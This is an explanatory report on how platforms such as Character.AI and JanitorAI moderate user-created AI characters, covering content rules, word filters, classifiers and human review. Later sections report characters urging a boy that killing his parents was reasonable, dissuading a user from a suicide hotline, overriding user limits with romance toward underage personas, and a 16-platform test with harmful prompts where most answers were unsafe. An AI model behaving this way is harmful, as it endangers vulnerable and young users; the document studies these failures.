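# Moderating user-created AI characters: platform rules, companion apps and user resistance

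## How platforms for user-created AI characters work

A character platform is a website or app where people write AI characters and publish them for others to talk to. A character may be a wizard from a children's book, a pop star, a strict piano teacher or a dangerous boyfriend. A user picks a character from a list and types messages to it. A language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, generates replies in the character's voice. Much of the conversation is role-play, in which the user and character act out a story together, and users can save a story and resume it weeks later. Character.AI, which two former Google engineers founded in 2021, is the best-known character platform, and JanitorAI is among its largest rivals.

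Users write the characters, but the company that runs the service sets the central rules, a single content policy for every character and conversation. Community norms, meaning what people on a platform or its forums treat as acceptable, often differ from company policy, and users also disagree among themselves. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, read 2,078 Reddit posts from communities that Character.AI users frequent. Some users complained that characters introduced unwanted sex and violence into stories, while many others complained that there was too little.

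### From a form to a conversation

Character.AI's creation page has two compulsory fields, Name and Greeting. The creator (the user who writes a character, as distinct from the users who later talk to it) uses the greeting to write the message that opens each chat. For example, the greeting for a hypothetical ship's surgeon called Tobias Wren could be "You're bleeding on my charts. Sit down and don't talk." This places the user in Wren's cabin with a wound and establishes that Wren gives the orders.

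Everything else on the form is optional. A tagline helps people find the character. A description can run to 500 characters, and the Definition field holds up to 32,000, or more than 5,000 words, which leaves room for Wren's history and samples of how he talks. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) covers about three million characters collected between July 2024 and January 2025. It found a long description on 33% of them and a filled-in Definition field on 4%. The 4% figure may be too low because visitors often cannot see the full text. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2025) reports that most platforms do not show it on a character's profile. In moderation, "character definition" means all the text a creator supplies, including the name and greeting. For most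 characters on Character.AI, that text is therefore little more than a name and an opening scene.

Last, the creator decides who can find Wren. Characters are public unless the creator changes the setting. People can open an unlisted character only from a direct link, and only the creator can open a private one. Character.AI says in its creator guide, *Character Book*, that the quick version of character creation takes less than a minute.

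JanitorAI requires more from creators. According to its creator guide, *The Basics*, every character needs an image, a name, a personality, an opening message and a label of either Limited (no adult content) or Limitless (adult content). Creators can also add a public biography with pictures and links, which the model never receives. The page that persuades a user to talk to Wren can therefore be quite different from the text that produces his behaviour, so a moderator who checks only the page may not learn how he behaves.

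When a user opens the chat, the character's greeting is already on the screen. Once the user replies, the service's software combines the character definition, the conversation so far and usually some instructions from the operator, and sends them to the language model, which generates a reply. The software adds that reply to the conversation and sends the longer text to the model after the user's next message. SillyTavern, a free program for talking to characters through a model of the user's choice, sends the character's name, description, personality and scenario with every request. Its developers call these permanent tokens, a token being a word or part of one. The program sends the first message only once, at the start.

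A model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, so in a long chat the oldest messages eventually drop out. JanitorAI advises creators to keep the permanent part under 2,500 tokens, because a longer one leaves less room for the story and earlier events drop out sooner. The creator's share of the text also shrinks as the chat grows. At the first reply, nearly everything the model receives about Wren comes from his creator. Once the conversation reaches 22,500 tokens, a 2,500-token definition makes up a tenth of the input, and the user and the model have written the rest. By then the plot may centre on the letter in the coat, which the creator doesn't know about.

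### Who wrote the reply

Suppose that two hundred messages into a chat, a character named Wren amputates the user's leg, and the message describes it in detail. Four parties shaped that message, though none of them wrote it as a novelist would. The creator made Wren an impatient surgeon, and the user brought up gangrene. The platform chose the model, adjusted it, and decided what its filter (software that blocks, deletes or replaces text it classes as breaking the rules) would allow. The company that originally trained the model determined much about whether and how it describes blood.

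Lee and Joseph describe this as a new form of fan fiction, in which one person sets the terms of a story and another writes it with a model. Kieserman and colleagues see creators as an additional layer of authorship, which adds to an older uncertainty about whether to blame a chatbot's maker, its operator or the person provoking it. They found no clear consensus among Character.AI's users about who is responsible when a character produces something unwanted. The lack of consensus is understandable, because a creator can fairly object that the offending line isn't in the character's definition, and the user can object that the character introduced the unwanted content.

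Changing the underlying model can change how a character talks, even if its creator hasn't edited it. Character.AI's staff opened a feedback thread on a chat model called PipSqueak 2 and got about 1,000 comments, almost all of them hostile, according to 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like*. The top comment called the model "way over dramatic".

Character.AI used to build its own models from scratch but has since turned to models made by other companies. In an interview recounted in Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*, Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, said the company now relied on open models such as DeepSeek and Meta's Llama. In October 2026 the present chief executive, Colin Adams, told a court that it was "post-training open-weight models", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*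 (2026), which quotes him second-hand. Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download, and post-training means training them further for a particular use. Wei and colleagues describe the same practice across the industry, and add that platforms often do it to keep characters consistent and to loosen the limits on what they will discuss. Wren may therefore run on a model that one company built and another trained further.

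### What each operator can control

Services divide the work differently, and an operator can enforce a rule only over the parts it holds.

| Arrangement | Example | Control over characters | Control over the model | Control over conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform with its own model | Character.AI | Can refuse, hide or remove them | Chooses, trains and replaces it | Can check every message |
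| Site where users choose the model | JanitorAI | Can refuse, hide or remove them | Controls only the model it supplies | Can check text on its own site, but cannot adjust an outside model |
| Library of definitions | Chub AI, for downloaded characters | Can delist them, but copies remain with users | None | None |
| App with one private persona | Replika | Designs the persona, which each user then customises | Chooses, trains and replaces it | Can check every message |

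Character.AI counts as a platform with its own model, even though that model is built on other companies' work, because users cannot connect a different one. JanitorAI supplies a model but also lets users connect one from elsewhere. Users who do so must also follow the outside provider's rules, and a refusal in the middle of a scene may come from a company that isn't named on the page. Some sites also let users adjust technical settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. Wei and colleagues note that others hide all of this from users.

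A pure library would only host text. Chub AI comes close for users who download a character as a file and load it into SillyTavern, where Chub AI can't see the conversation. But Chub AI also offers chat on its own site, so it belongs in two rows of the table, and regulators have not treated it as just a library. In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent it the same kind of formal questions about protecting children that it sent Character.AI, according to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. eSafety reports that Chub AI later withdrew from Australia.

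Replika is a companion app, a term for any product built for ongoing social or romantic conversation with an AI. Many character platforms also fit that description, but each Replika user shapes a single persona that nobody else talks to. Replika therefore has no gallery of characters to moderate and no separate creator to hold responsible, which is why Wei and colleagues left it out of their comparison of 16 character platforms. It is included here because it shows what happens when a company that controls every part of a relationship changes its rules.

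### Why posts are easier to moderate

Posts on a social network exist before anyone reads them and are the same for every reader, so a moderator can review a post once and make a decision that holds for everyone. Character.AI has profiles, follower lists and user content, and Lee and Joseph observe that this satisfies two standard academic definitions of a social media site. But its users interact with one another almost exclusively by talking to each other's characters. Each of these conversations doesn't exist until a user starts typing, and no third person sees it.

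Character-level moderation judges a character by its definition, image and labels, before or after it goes public. It resembles the review of posts, because a definition, unlike a conversation, stays fixed. Conversation-level moderation judges messages while a user talks with the character. In Kieserman and colleagues' sample of 1,468 of the most popular characters on Character.AI, the median character had about 28.8 million interactions, counting message exchanges across all users. A moderator who approves such a character's definition has read only a few lines of text, while its conversations run to tens of millions of exchanges. Most characters get far less use (the median across the researchers' whole collection was 733 interactions), so a careful human review of every definition would mostly cover characters that hardly anyone talks to.

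An operator that runs the model has one advantage over a social network. Its own software produces half of the conversation, so the operator can check each reply before the user sees it. This requires inspecting every private exchange, and only automated filters can keep up with that volume.

Filters make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is acceptable content wrongly blocked, such as Wren's amputation scene being cut off on a platform whose rules permit gore in a sea story. A false negative is forbidden content wrongly let through. For example, a user in real distress might speak of it through the wounded sailor, and Wren might answer in character and encourage the sailor to die. The rules forbid that, but a filter could miss the reply because it reads like part of a gloomy sea story. Making a given filter stricter reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

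When violations are rare, even an accurate filter can block more acceptable messages than violations. Suppose one message in a thousand breaks the rules, and a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of acceptable messages. In a million messages, it stops 900 of the 1,000 violations but also blocks 9,990 acceptable messages, about eleven for each violation it stops. These rates are invented, but the effect is general, and it helps explain why a company can regard its filter as accurate while its users consider it absurd.

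### How large the platforms are

Character.AI has the most complete usage figures, though they should be treated with some caution. Lee and Joseph cite press reports that it had more than 20 million monthly users in October 2024, who averaged over an hour a day on the service. Anand later gave the same number of users and 80 minutes a day. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* compares that time with 95 minutes for TikTok, 84 for YouTube and 70 for Instagram. The most recent figures are about 12 million monthly users and about 120 minutes a day, from a sworn declaration that Adams filed on 13 October 2026, the day after the company entered bankruptcy.

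Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, points out that Adams did not state whether he measured either figure before or after the company closed open-ended chat to under-18s, a process it began in October 2025. The figures suggest a smaller and more devoted public, but the average would also rise if lighter users left and nobody chatted for longer. A footnote to another filing, which Rijo examined in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (2026), gives a much bigger number, 163 million. It counts current and past users together, so it measures the platform's reach over its whole life and is a poor guide to its present size.

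Kieserman and colleagues put the total number of characters on Character.AI at 18 million. Between April and August 2025, they collected 5,761,412 of them, made by 337,863 creators, an average of about 17 each. These creators were probably more active than most, since the search started from a list that the company had curated. The median user in Lee and Joseph's data had made two characters.

Other platforms are usually measured by visits, which count one person many times. Among the 16 platforms that Wei and colleagues compared in 2025, JanitorAI had 102.8 million visits a month, SpicyChat 34.4 million and Chub AI 10.6 million, while the smallest, Botify AI, had about half a million. Character.AI may soon have a new owner. On 2 December 2026 the company named the winning bidder for its platform in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bidder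 plans to keep the service running if the court approves.

Character.AI hosts more conversation than human moderators could follow. If only one in ten of its 12 million monthly users opened the app on a given day and stayed for the average two hours, they would produce 2.4 million hours of conversation. The company has to rely on general rules, written in advance, to govern private stories that other people write and it has not seen. These rules may not suit every story, since a single rule about graphic injury must cover Wren's cabin, a horror serial, a first-aid tutor, and a chat in which somebody describes an injury to their own arm.

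## Deciding what characters users may create

A policy writer can ban a kind of character, allow it under a label, or leave it alone. Some services also restrict characters by the user's age or by where the characters appear, so that adults can find one on the website but nobody can find it in the phone app. Two research teams have counted what people create on Character.AI, and their figures give some idea of what a ban would remove.

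### What users make

Lee and Joseph analysed 2,135,118 English-language greetings by about a million users. They looked for names from fandoms (fictional worlds or celebrities with a following) and counted a character only when the match was hard to mistake, such as a full name or two names from the same series. By this cautious test, 25.5% of the characters came from a fandom. Counting any single matching name raised the share to 53.8%.

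To find plots that recur across fandoms, researchers removed the names from greetings and used software to group similar ones. The most popular romance was a shy crush at school. Toxic relationships with men were also common, including boyfriends who cheat or turn aggressive, mafia bosses in arranged marriages, and a gamer who won't look up from his screen. Human readers agreed with the software's label 69% of the time, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact shares. Two annotators also judged who held power in a sample of greetings. They rated the user as having less power than the other characters in 42.8% of their answers and more in 16.8%.

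Kieserman and colleagues took two samples from the 5.76 million characters in their dataset, the 1,468 most popular and 1,000 chosen at random, and coded what each of the 2,468 definitions set up.

| Feature of the definition | Popular characters | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Character from an existing fandom | 39% | 57% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
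| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| School setting | 20% | 14% |
| Unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Organised crime | 8% | 3% |

When an intimate story involves unequal power, the character usually has more of it, as a boss, a prince or a class bully. Nearly every theme that worries regulators is more common among the popular characters than in the random sample. A ban on violent or abusive characters would therefore remove about one character in eight overall, but more than one in five of the most used. The 57% figure for fandoms is close to Lee and Joseph's looser figure, which suggests that the two teams' results differ mainly because of their methods.

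Both teams studied what creators wrote but did not see any conversations with the characters. Kieserman and colleagues leave open whether a violent description reliably produces a violent character, so a moderator can't use these percentages to measure the amount of harm.

### What users complain about

Kieserman and colleagues read 2,078 Reddit posts from seven communities. The newest posts date from late 2024, and 830 were included because they concern "addiction" to the service, so the sample can't serve as a poll, but it does show what people object to. Some users got more romance or sex than they wanted. One complimented a character once and she proposed, and others met flirtation in stories about parents and children. A far larger group got less than they wanted, and described filters that blocked a kiss or stopped a reply halfway.

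A stricter rule would please the first group but annoy the second. Both groups, though, were complaining about a character that departed from the story they had chosen, which is an argument for giving users the choice. Kieserman and colleagues suggest letting users hide characters meant for intimacy, and adding trigger warnings like those on the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own.

When a character misbehaved, some users blamed the company and others blamed creators. One user blamed "trash" experiences on people who don't understand how to use the site. Some asked the person complaining what they had done to make the character behave that way, or suspected that characters learn from strangers' chats. A few creators took misbehaving characters offline to rework them, while others put a disclaimer in the greeting.

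A rule for creators can fairly cover only what they wrote. JanitorAI's *Dead Dove and Content Warnings*, updated on 20 June 2026, stays within that limit by requiring creators to label a theme only if they put it in the character. JanitorAI requires the tag "Dead Dove" on most dark material. It is a fan fiction term for a story that contains exactly the grim things it advertises.

### Short rules and long ones

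Character.AI publishes a short list of principles. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, captured the list on 11 May 2026 and found it unchanged on 21 October. JanitorAI has twelve separate content policies and revised one on 5 November. The table also includes three services that fall between them, based on Isekai Zero's creator guide, Storychat's *User Guide*, and Friends & Fables' *Content Guidelines & Moderation for Public Content*, which covers an AI version of tabletop role-playing.

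| Service | Date of the rules | Sexual content | Dark themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | May 2026, same text in October | Bans pornographic content and nudity | Encourages "bold storytelling" but bans real-world violence |
| JanitorAI | April to November 2026 | Allows it between adults, under a label | Allows them in fiction, under a label |
| Isekai Zero | May 2026 | Allows it if every character consents | Allows them |
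| Storychat | May 2026 | Bans pornographic content, but adults can turn off a filter to see milder material | Adults can reach them on the website, never in the apps |
| Friends & Fables | April 2026 | Bans explicit images in published work | Allows them if they aren't the whole point, and leaves private worlds alone |

Short rules leave creators unsure what they may make. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content* quotes a Character.AI clause that bars depictions of "real-world violence, torture, gore". A creator can't tell whether "real-world" applies only to the violence or also to the gore. That leaves it unclear whether Tobias Wren's amputations are bold storytelling or break the rules.

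Longer rules settle more cases, sometimes with strange results. JanitorAI's *Real Life Tragedies*, updated on 18 June 2026, allows creators to publish Napoleon as a character but not a living politician. It also allows stories set in the First World War but not stories that consist only of fighting Nazis. The December 2024 version of AI Dungeon's *Community Guidelines* bans discriminatory content but makes an exception for Dwarves who hate Elves.

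Even detailed rules leave moderators some discretion. JanitorAI's *Content Guidelines Glossary* makes moderators' decisions final and promises only a general reason for them. Moderators may remove a fantasy creature that looks too much like a real animal and give "Bestiality" as the reason, and the company won't debate that label.

### Sexual content

Character.AI probably has reasons besides protecting children for banning pornographic content and nudity. Child safety was the obvious reason when anyone in the United States could open an account at 13, but ConductAtlas still recorded the ban months after the company closed open-ended chat to under-18s. App stores may be another reason. Storychat lets adults turn off its filter on the web but not in its iPhone and Android apps.

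One argument for allowing erotic characters is that adults are already free to read and write erotica. Kieserman and colleagues add that people with stigmatised interests may be using characters to explore them privately, and that heavy restriction could push these users to less regulated services. Allowing such characters can also bring in revenue. Chub AI opened a paid chat service in 2023, and its founder told Fortune that the site had since passed $1 million in annualised revenue.

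Services that allow sexual content still have to set rules on consent. Isekai Zero permits unequal power but requires every character to choose sex freely. JanitorAI's *Violence*, updated on 18 June 2026, permits sexual assault and "dubious consent" in stories that are strictly fictional, carry a warning and don't endorse such acts in real life. Isekai Zero's rule protects users, who are usually the other person in the scene, from characters written to force them. The case for JanitorAI's rule is that plots about coercion are old and common in fiction, and that someone who picks a character with that warning knows what to expect. But the warning covers only what the creator wrote, so it doesn't help a user whose character turns coercive unprompted. One Reddit poster shared a screenshot of a character describing coercive sex and included a warning for others whom such scenes distress.

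### Characters who are minors, or look like them

Character.AI and JanitorAI both ban the sexual exploitation of children, but Character.AI has hosted many teenage characters, while JanitorAI's *Minor Related Content*, updated on 15 June 2026, bans every character and user persona under 18, however wholesome. A story may mention a ten-year-old daughter in passing, but she can't have featured dialogue in the opening message. Isekai Zero allows school stories only if they don't carry an 18+ tag, and it bans flirtation involving characters in secondary-school uniform, whatever their stated age.

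About 5% of the popular Character.AI characters studied by Kieserman and colleagues have definitions that include someone with a stated age of 13 to 17. Only 344 of the 1,468 definitions give an age, and 21% of those, or about 72, include someone in that range. These counts don't support the claim in the paper's discussion section that an "overwhelming majority" of characters are underage-coded. Counting stated ages does miss some teenagers, since a fifth of the popular characters have a school setting.

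Teenage users might reasonably want characters of their own age, and many anime heroes are still at school. Katsuki Bakugo, a pupil in the series *My Hero Academia*, had 234 million chats in Lee and Joseph's data. But Kieserman and colleagues point out that nothing stops an adult from describing a child and scripting flirtatious behaviour. Even if a character's definition is innocent, a user can steer the chat towards sex in private. That risk is greatest on a site whose model will write sex scenes, so JanitorAI's ban on even wholesome child characters is easier to defend than the same ban would be on Character.AI.

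JanitorAI's moderators judge a character's age by the impression it would give without the stated number. They look for compulsory schooling, guardians, childlike behaviour and repeated words such as "tiny". A creator may age Bakugo up, but needs to show him as a convincing adult in the artwork and give him an adult life. The test will exclude some adult characters. A shy, petite woman of 30 who lives under her parents' supervision could fail it, because JanitorAI treats any ambiguity as a violation. That strictness seems reasonable, since the opposite mistake would let through child characters labelled as adults.

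### Self-harm and eating disorders

The published rules on suicide and self-harm nearly agree. Character.AI asks users to take care when discussing these subjects and bans promoting or glorifying them, according to ConductAtlas' *Wellbeing and Self-Harm Content Prohibition*. The ban extends to body shaming and extreme fitness content. JanitorAI's *Suicide And Self-harm*, updated on 2 April 2026, lets a character have suicidal thoughts in a serious story. It forbids describing methods, romanticizing suicide, presenting eating disorders as something to aspire to, and telling a user to die, even as a joke.

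Talking about self-harm and suicide helps some people, which is the reason not to ban the whole subject. Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity, makes this point in *Developing and implementing self-harm and suicide content policies*, but advises stricter rules for sites aimed at young people. One of the Reddit users in Kieserman and colleagues' study replayed situations that had once triggered mental health episodes and said this had helped their recovery.

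Samaritans also warns that a large volume of such content may harm someone even when no single piece would. Character rules are poorly suited to limiting volume, because a moderator approves one definition and the model can then generate content on its theme for as long as the user keeps typing. The charity suggests letting users block themes and tags, which JanitorAI's labels make possible.

Lee and Joseph found a group of greetings that would be hard to moderate under either policy. In these greetings, a character catches the user self-harming and comforts them. The scene gives no instructions and nobody praises the injury, but the injury prompts the tenderness. Moderators might disagree about whether this romanticises self-harm or shows a lonely person asking for comfort. A ban would remove the comfort as well as the cue to self-harm, whereas a label would let someone in recovery avoid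 the scene.

### Real people

Character.AI tells users not to impersonate public figures or private individuals without permission or "outside of permissible contexts". ConductAtlas' *Impersonation Prohibition* notes that the company doesn't define that phrase. Lee and Joseph counted 2.2 billion interactions with characters based on real people, most of them K-pop performers. One popular character casts the singer Jungkook as a chief executive and the user as his assistant, and in the greeting he says that "good girls don't talk back". Creators have no way to know whether the company considers this a permissible context or doesn't enforce its rule.

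JanitorAI's *Harassment*, as revised on 5 November 2026, sets a clearer rule. It allows widely recognised celebrities but bars private individuals, streamers, influencers and sex workers, even when they appear only as a Minecraft skin or a cartoon avatar. Many of the celebrities in Lee and Joseph's data are YouTubers, whom this rule excludes. JanitorAI gives no reason, but a plausible one is that streamers have much of a film star's public exposure without the same access to lawyers.

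Fans wrote stories about real people long before chatbots, and banning all characters based on them would also stop parody. These arguments are weak in some cases. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI users had made characters based on the murdered British teenager Brianna Ghey, and on Molly Russell and Sewell Setzer, who both died by suicide at 14. Labelling the characters would not help the families. JanitorAI bans depictions of real crime victims and real minors.

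Platforms can also limit characters by age. In *Character.AI Restricts Minors from Interacting With Bots Based on Real People*, Harrison Dupré reported that Character.AI appeared to have blocked under-18s from characters such as Elon Musk and Selena Gomez, and from popular fandom characters. That may protect young users, but it doesn't help the people whose names and faces are used. Fandom characters also have owners who may object, and Disney has demanded removals.

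### Characters who pose as therapists or doctors

Character.AI's guidelines forbid users from seeking or giving medical, legal, financial or tax advice on the service, according to ConductAtlas. In Lee and Joseph's data, which end in January 2025, the ninth most used character was called Psychologist and had 197 million chats. It greets users by asking what brings them here today. None of the twelve policies in JanitorAI's glossary covers false credentials.

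The case for banning characters that claim a professional qualification is that the claim can persuade people to trust advice when they are least able to judge it, and perhaps to put off seeing a professional. On the other side, one Reddit user found characters more empathetic and open-minded than real professionals, though a testimonial can't show whether anyone got better. A possible compromise is to label the characters. Lee and Joseph agree that a warning is easy to add to a therapist character's greeting, but they have doubts about the conversation afterwards, which the company can't easily control.

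A rule about job titles would restrict too much. Wren is a doctor, and at least one Reddit user liked to play therapist to troubled television characters. It would be more useful to ask whether a character's definition invites users to bring their own illness or distress. Psychologist's greeting does. A user could still describe a real rash to Wren, though his greeting doesn't invite it.

### A possessive mafia boyfriend

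Violence and abuse are harder to write rules for, because they are part of the attraction in many of these stories. For example, a hypothetical character called Luca Ferrante is 32 and runs an invented crime family, and the user owes him money. In the greeting, he pockets the user's phone, posts a guard at the door and promises to kill anyone who touches the user. Character.AI has many similar characters, including one called "Mafia Boss Fling" that Kieserman and colleagues found had 133.8 million interactions.

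JanitorAI's policy on violence allows organised crime and coercive control in fiction, so Luca is acceptable there. His creator must add the Dead Dove tag and specific warnings about organised crime and psychological abuse. If the creator forgets, moderators correct the tags and leave Luca up, unless the misuse is repeated or malicious. JanitorAI bans real criminal organisations, so Luca can belong to "the mafia" but not to Cosa Nostra.

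JanitorAI also forbids creators to glorify abuse. Read literally, the rule could cover Luca, whose creator wants him to be attractive, and it would remove much of the dark romance that the labels are meant to permit. The policy works only if moderators take "glorify" to mean praising real abuse, and it doesn't require them to read it that way.

The Character.AI clauses archived by ConductAtlas do not mention organised crime or coercive control. Whether Luca is allowed depends on whether the company treats his threats as bold storytelling or as content that "harms, intimidates, or endangers others". Its filters may produce a different result, since they sometimes misclassify fantasy violence. Luca also needs no warning label, so users must judge him by his name and greeting.

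Which of the two services is stricter depends on the character. Their policies differ most clearly on sex. Character.AI bans pornographic scenes, while JanitorAI would allow one and, with the right warning, would also allow Luca to force himself on the user. Isekai Zero would allow the guard at the door but forbid the assault. If the creator instead made Luca a 17-year-old school gang leader who does nothing worse than glare, JanitorAI would ban him outright, whereas Character.AI has hosted many teenagers like him.

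### The argument from fiction

Luca's defenders can argue that similar characters are common in novels. Kieserman and colleagues suspect that the kidnapping plots on Character.AI come from romantic fantasy novels such as *A Court of Thorns and Roses*, in which a woman falls in love with her captor. Lee and Joseph consider most of the platform fairly benign fan fiction and find that its difficult men closely resemble those in published romance. Nobody asks novelists to make a jealous hero repulsive, and readers can enjoy him without wanting a partner like him.

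The usual reply is that a novel doesn't respond to its reader. Luca speaks to "you", and his next line depends on what you have just told him. Kieserman and colleagues argue that this can create an illusion of a mutual relationship, in a story that has no built-in end. Some of the Reddit users in their study posted screen-time records of more than 19 hours in a day. Another user, who spent almost seven hours a day, had hoped to feel less lonely but felt lonelier. These posts can't show how common the problem is, or whether dark themes make it worse. A character who is a kind piano teacher might hold someone's attention just as long. If the danger is responsiveness, it applies to gentle characters too and is a weak reason to single out Luca.

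People have also role-played with one another for decades, on forums and around gaming tables, and they respond to each other as an AI character responds to its user. But a human partner may notice that the other player is 14 or has stopped treating the story as fiction.

The difference from a novel matters most when a character's words apply to the user's own life. Fortune describes a lawsuit in which two Texas families allege that a character told a young user that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time. A villain in a novel might say this to another character, but if the families are right, this character said it to a real boy about his own parents. Such cases support a rule limiting what a character may urge the user to do, whatever the genre. JanitorAI's suicide policy already works this way, since it allows a character to be suicidal but not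 to encourage the user to die. The rule is hard to apply when users talk about themselves through a fictional role, such as a wounded sailor, but it still allows most dark fiction.

The remaining concern is that a child may be reading. Common Sense Media, a US group that reviews media for families, concluded that nobody under 18 should use Character.AI, citing documented cases of characters encouraging self-harm and having sexual conversations with minors. This is a reason to keep children out, but it is a reason to restrict adults only where a service can't tell them from children. eSafety found that none of the four services it questioned had robust age checks between July and September 2025. Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026.

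How much freedom an operator can give adult fiction therefore depends on its age checks. JanitorAI's rules assume that every user is an adult, and the company says its tags help people find the themes they want as well as avoid the ones they don't. A 14-year-old who gets in can use the same tags to find Luca.

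## Checking characters before and after publication

When a creator publishes a character such as Luca Ferrante, the mafia boss, the operator's software has a few seconds to check the character's text against the rules before he becomes public. Afterward, the operator can still label him as adult or rank him lower in search results, but removal usually depends on someone noticing and reporting him.

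### Word lists

The cheapest check is a filter that compares the creator's text with a list of forbidden words and refuses it if there is a match. It costs almost nothing to run and immediately tells the creator that something is wrong. Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that Character.AI uses a basic filter of this kind against slurs and profanity, but they also found a published character described as a "pedophile", a word one would expect any such list to include. The character was still online several months after they reported it to the company.

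Checks also miss names that creators make no attempt to disguise. In March 2026, Futurism typed simple keywords into Character.AI's search and found characters based on the killers at Sandy Hook, Columbine and several other massacres. Futurism had reported on the same kind of character in December 2024, so the company had had more than a year to add the names to a blocklist.

A longer list would have stopped these characters, but it would have blocked harmless ones too. One of the Columbine killers shares his name with many living people, and the description of a detective may well mention the paedophile he is hunting. A list also misses anything a creator can put in other words. Luca's greeting, for example, describes what amounts to a kidnapping without using any word that a platform could sensibly ban.

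A creator whose detective is wrongly blocked complains the same day, while a forbidden character that gets through may go unnoticed until someone looks for it. An operator that judges its list by complaints will therefore probably conclude that the list is too strict.

### Classifiers and rare violations

A classifier is software trained on examples that people have sorted. It scores how likely a character's whole text is to break a rule, and the operator decides what score is high enough to block the character or send it to a human reviewer. A good classifier can recognise a description of a kidnapping that never uses the word. But like a message filter, it has trouble with rare violations.

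In an invented example, a platform has 1,000,000 characters, and 1% of them break the rules. Its classifier catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the characters that follow the rules.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the rules | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Within the rules | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| All characters | 57,500 | 942,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 8,000 of the 57,500 flags, or about 14%, are correct. If the platform automatically blocks every flagged character, about six in seven of the blocked characters will have broken no rules, and 2,000 forbidden characters will still be published. If only one character in a thousand broke the rules, fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct.

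The operator can require a higher score before it acts. Suppose the stricter setting catches only half the violations but wrongly flags only 0.5% of permitted characters. About half the flags are then right, but 5,000 forbidden characters get through instead of 2,000. Which setting is better depends on the rule. Most operators would accept many wrong flags to catch a few more sexualised child characters, but they probably shouldn't do the same for gore in a sea story.

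### Human review

Human reviewers can separate the correct flags from the mistaken ones. At two minutes each, the 57,500 flags in the example would take about 1,900 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Applied to the 18 million characters on Character.AI, the same invented rates would give just over a million flags and about 18 years' work. Appeals, multiple languages and definitions thousands of words long would add to the work. A company with millions of users could still hire enough reviewers, so I would be sceptical of any large platform that called the job impossible.

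Small services have fewer people to moderate content. Rudolf Fancsiki runs a role-play app called AICHIKI from Romania with his wife, and the two of them review flagged content themselves. "Me and my wife have to read all kinds of crazy stuff," he says in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). On other services, the Bureau found a character looking for a "perfect suicide partner" and an uncle who promised to love the user in a "twisted and forbidden way". The problems with these characters are obvious even without special training, so either no reviewer had read them or the operators didn't mind.

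Reviewers need to read a character's greeting as well as its profile. About a week after Sewell Setzer's family sued Character.AI in October 2024, Dupré's *After Teen's Suicide, Character.AI Is Still Hosting Dozens of Suicide-Themed Chatbots* described a character with 1.5 million chats. Its profile called it a "supportive AI character" for people with depression and suicidal thoughts, but its greeting cast the user as someone about to take their own life. A reviewer who saw only the profile could have approved the character as mental health support.

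Other profiles were explicit. One described a 15-year-old with "a dream of a shared suicide" and suggested that users ask him about it. Character.AI had banned glorifying suicide since at least October 2023. All the profiles Dupré found were still active when the article appeared.

### What the text leaves out

Some of the characters in Dupré's investigation would have passed a careful review of their profiles. The profile of "Angel to Dead" promised crisis intervention, and one of its suggested prompts asked what resources were available. When Dupré asked it for a suicide hotline, it objected that the user already had an angel to talk to. The model generated that line by playing an angel who wants to be needed, and the creator probably didn't write it. A moderator could have found the problem only by talking to the character.

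Lee and Joseph found that few creators on Character.AI fill in the long Definition field, so moderators often have very little to review, perhaps just a name and a greeting. The model supplies everything else, including how readily the character flirts and how it responds to a user in distress. It can also override what the creator or user asked for. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, reports that the model seems to lean towards romance and drifts away from the limits users set. Some of the young users described adult characters making advances to underage personas.

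A character with a harmless name can still give harmful replies. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, published in May 2026, ran nine simulated users through 25 scenarios on Character.AI. The researchers worried that characters such as "Alice the Bully" would inflate the results, so they used two with milder names, "Boyfriend" and "Arranged Girlfriend". They still classed 35.7% of the replies as harmful. Two characters can't represent 18 million, but a reviewer reading those names would have had no reason to expect so many harmful replies.

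### The test of 16 platforms

Wei and colleagues presented the largest test of how user-created characters behave at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. On each of 16 platforms, they chose 100 popular characters and 100 random ones from the default listing. Their 5,000 questions came from SALAD-Bench, a collection of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers from chatbots in 16 categories, including fraud, defamation, illegal activities and adult content.

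The researchers asked each character 50 questions, so the popular group and the random group on a platform each covered the whole set once. They opened a new chat for every question. They asked each question twice in a row, because some characters give a fixed first reply whatever the user types. An AI model called MD-Judge rated the combined answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or higher counted as unsafe. For comparison, the team put the same questions to ten general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

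The characters gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions on average, compared with 17.7% for the general models. Platforms ranged from just under 39% at LoveScape to about 80% at Joyland, while every general model stayed below 25%. The gap was widest on questions that invite prejudice or false beliefs, where the typical platform gave unsafe answers about 60% of the time and general models almost never did.

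Popular characters scored worse than random ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight of those. Even in the clearest cases, it was only about ten percentage points. Wei and colleagues suspect that strict safety measures make characters less appealing, which would give platforms a reason to avoid such measures. On Character.AI, at least, creators more often wrote the popular characters to be violent, which may be a simpler explanation for part of the difference.

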